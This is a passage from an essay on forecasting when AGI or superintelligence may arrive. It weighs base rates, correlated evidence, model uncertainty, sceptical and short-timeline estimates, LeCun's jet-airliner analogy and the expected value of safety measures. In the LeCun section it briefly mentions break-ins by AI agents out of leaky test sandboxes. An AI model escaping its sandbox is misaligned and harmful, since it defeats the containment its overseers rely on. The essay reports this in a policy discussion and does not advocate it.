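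It helps to check whether one error would undo several signs. Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher by several simple methods, but three of these rely on information from Anthropic or its employees. One extrapolates from employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, another extrapolates from a graph that Anthropic published, and a third gives December 2027 only if the employees' reports are accurate. People's opinions are not fully independent either, since the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano both drew on METR's report.

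A forecaster can also change the milestone midway, by starting with a base rate for AGI, adding evidence about programming and ending with a date for superintelligence. Giving each step its own probability is safer. If AI research has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028, and virtually all other cognitive work then has a 60% chance of following by 2030, the chance of both is 36%. The forecast's assumptions can also change midway. A 50% forecast that assumes no slowdown falls to 40% after allowing for a 20% chance of a slowdown that lasts past 2030.

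The interpretation of a forecast can change even when its wording is fixed. At a public discussion at Georgetown University in November, as 林 (2026) reports in *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究*, Newport suggested that a future intelligent system might consist of many AI programs, each with its own task. Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre there, thought that many AI agents working together might amount to a kind of superintelligence. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether such a collection would count.

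The last mistake is false precision. Nobody can tell a ratio of 10 from one of 8 or 13, but a ratio of 8 gives 31% and a ratio of 13 gives 42%. The measurements behind the ratio are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the time horizons by 28–47%. "About one in three" is as exact as this calculation can be. A range is often better. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance that the record would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

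### Allowing for a mistaken model

All of this arithmetic could be correct and the approach still wrong. The usual remedy is to mix two estimates, one from the model and one to fall back on if the model is worthless:

final probability = (chance the model is sound × its answer) + (chance it is not × the fallback)

The fallback probability, for use if the model is wrong, has to come from outside the model. The LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of a few per cent by 2030, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply well over half if nobody slows the work down. Someone who trusted no argument, including their own, might settle on 20%. With a one-in-five chance that the model is wrong, the model's 36% becomes 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 33%.

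Mixing greatly changes extreme answers but hardly affects moderate ones. Someone whose argument gives 0.1%, and who sees a 10% chance that the argument is mistaken, should say about 2%, twenty times as much. With the same doubt, someone whose model gives 99% should say about 91%.

A model's record can help a reader decide how much weight to give it. Suppose a reader was 80% sure of the AI Futures Project's August model, and thought a speed-up like November's had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. The most aggressive version of the model gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance. Since 0.8 × 4% is 3.2% and 0.2 × 20% is 4%, the reader's confidence in the model should fall to at most 3.2/7.2, or about 44%.

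Lifland and colleagues instead kept the model and filtered its simulated histories. When they required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold one in November, the predicted dates moved later, because growth between the two months was slower than in most of the histories they had kept using the November figure alone. A model can still be useful just after an unexpected result, but its forecasts depend heavily on which facts the forecasters make it match.

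### A sceptical judgement and a short-timeline judgement

Sceptics can accept everything that AI has done and still make a strong case, mainly by arguing that its results are much worse when people have to judge them. In a test called CRUX, described by 林, AI agents were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors assessed the results. In the first round, the agents had six days and coped with the engineering but made little progress on the questions. In October the testers tried again with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, giving each agent seven days and $10,000 for model use. The experiments were better designed, but the authors still rated both results as rejections. The agents had trouble responding to criticism, abandoning approaches that weren't working and explaining what their research contributed. The test covered only two cases, and the authors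 knew that an AI had done the work.

The sceptic can add that each round of improvement may be harder than the last. Newport argued in November that recursive self-improvement could run short of computing power, data to train on and check against, or major scientific ideas. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, similarly argues that knowledge in general gets harder to extend as it grows. He wrote just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found in 88 hours, so he was not denying that AI could do remarkable things.

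The best argument for short timelines starts with the four years left until 2030. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would double seven times by then, from 27 hours to more than a year and a half of full-time work. If horizons on real research are a ninth as long, they would still be over two months. CRUX's agents improved between the two rounds, and a rejection in October 2026 is weak evidence about December 2030. Anthropic also argues that people could keep choosing the research questions while AI sped up everything else.

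Short timelines don't require a perfect forecasting record. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 even at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the lower of their two estimates, but they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

The table turns both cases into numbers. They are illustrative, and each ratio assumes that the reader has already counted the rows above it.

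| Input | Sceptic | Short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for AGI in 2027–2030 | 1.1% | 6% |
| Gains on checkable work | 3 | 6 |
| Faster research at Anthropic | 1.3 | 4 |
| Poor results on work that people judge | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Result | 3% | 58% |
| After a one-in-five chance of being wrong, with a 20% fallback | 6% | 50% |

Three inputs account for the gap. The prior matters most, making one side's odds almost six times the other's. The sceptic uses Davidson's best guess and counts from 1956, while the other side uses Davidson's most optimistic figure and counts from 2012.

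The acceleration at Anthropic makes a threefold difference. The sceptic gives it little weight because outsiders can't see most of the evidence, and because, as METR admits, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. The other side trusts METR's judgement and expects the acceleration to continue.

They also disagree about whether gains on checkable work will carry over to judgement, which makes a difference of a factor of about two and a half. This disagreement is probably the easiest of the three to investigate, because testers can repeat exercises like CRUX every few months, preferably with more cases and with assessors who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work.

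### LeCun's jet airliners

Some people think it is too early to act on any of these probabilities. The best-known version of this argument also uses aircraft. According to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, which PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates to 19 October 2023, he said that regulating the most advanced AI would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. According to a copy of the interview on the site Today in the Markets, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody has a design that can learn as well as a cat.

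LeCun gave the fullest version in May 2024, in a post replying to a researcher who was leaving OpenAI and had called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). He imagined someone in 1925 demanding a way to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that jets became safe through "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements" (post reproduced in Decision Management Community, *Yann LeCun*).

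LeCun is right that nobody in 1925 could have written good rules for jet engines, but his history is weaker elsewhere. He implied that no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic non-stop, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown had done it in 1919. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, so it already had inspectors and procedures to build on when jets arrived. People also died while jets were being refined. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. Engineers could learn from those crashes because the deaths were almost entirely limited to the people on board.

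The comparison also depends on AGI being far off, which is the point in dispute. Jet airliners entered service in 1952, so someone worrying about them in 1925 was 27 years early. In 1949, when the Comet first flew, the same worry would have been sensible. LeCun's argument works if AI is now where jet aviation was in 1925, and someone who gives AGI even a 6% chance of arriving by 2030 can't be sure of that.

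LeCun has not changed his mind. In October 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he told an audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He says that AI only reproduces what people already know, though he now makes an exception for mathematics and software. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blames that summer's break-ins by AI agents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their models, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, that is a reason to require better sandboxes now, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

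### What a low probability can justify

Williams thinks that sceptics without a decisive argument have to plan for being wrong, and adds that the sceptics' best arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. This matters for planning because much of the preparation for AGI in 2029 would still be useful if AGI came in 2045.

A simple calculation shows when preparing is worth the cost. Suppose that if AGI arrives by 2030, there is a one-in-five chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, about a tenth of a year's world output. Suppose also that some measure would prevent a tenth of that loss. The measure is worth:

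chance of AGI × 1/5 × 1/10 × $10 trillion

The expected benefit is $12 billion at the sceptic's 6% and $100 billion at 50%. If the measure costs $5 billion, both sides should pay for it, without needing to settle their dispute first. If it costs $50 billion, only the side with short timelines should. The more a measure costs, the more the probability matters, so a sceptic can consistently support inspections and emergency plans while opposing a long halt to development.

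RAND researchers apply similar reasoning to American strategy in a paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown, they want the government to spend money now to keep its options open. Their proposals include safety research, crisis plans, officials who understand the technology, and ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how seriously people take this.

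People can abuse the calculation by making the loss as large as they like. If the disaster is the end of humanity and all its possible descendants, they can set the loss so high that even a one-in-a-billion chance justifies any sacrifice. The evidence about AI then no longer affects the answer, and the same argument would work for any other catastrophe that nobody can rule out. The sceptic's 6%, by contrast, came from base rates and measurements that others can dispute.

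The share of the loss that a measure prevents deserves more attention. In the example it was a tenth, but for most real proposals nobody has measured it, and it could be negative if a rule drove research to places with fewer safeguards. A company might also support a rule mainly because its competitors couldn't afford to comply. LeCun made that accusation in 2023, saying that companies calling for regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety".

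A government could use the same reasoning to justify haste, arguing that even a small chance of a rival reaching superintelligence first is intolerable, so it should drop its own safety tests. That argument needs to include the extra risk from dropping the tests, just as the case for a pause needs to include the medicines and other benefits that a pause would delay.
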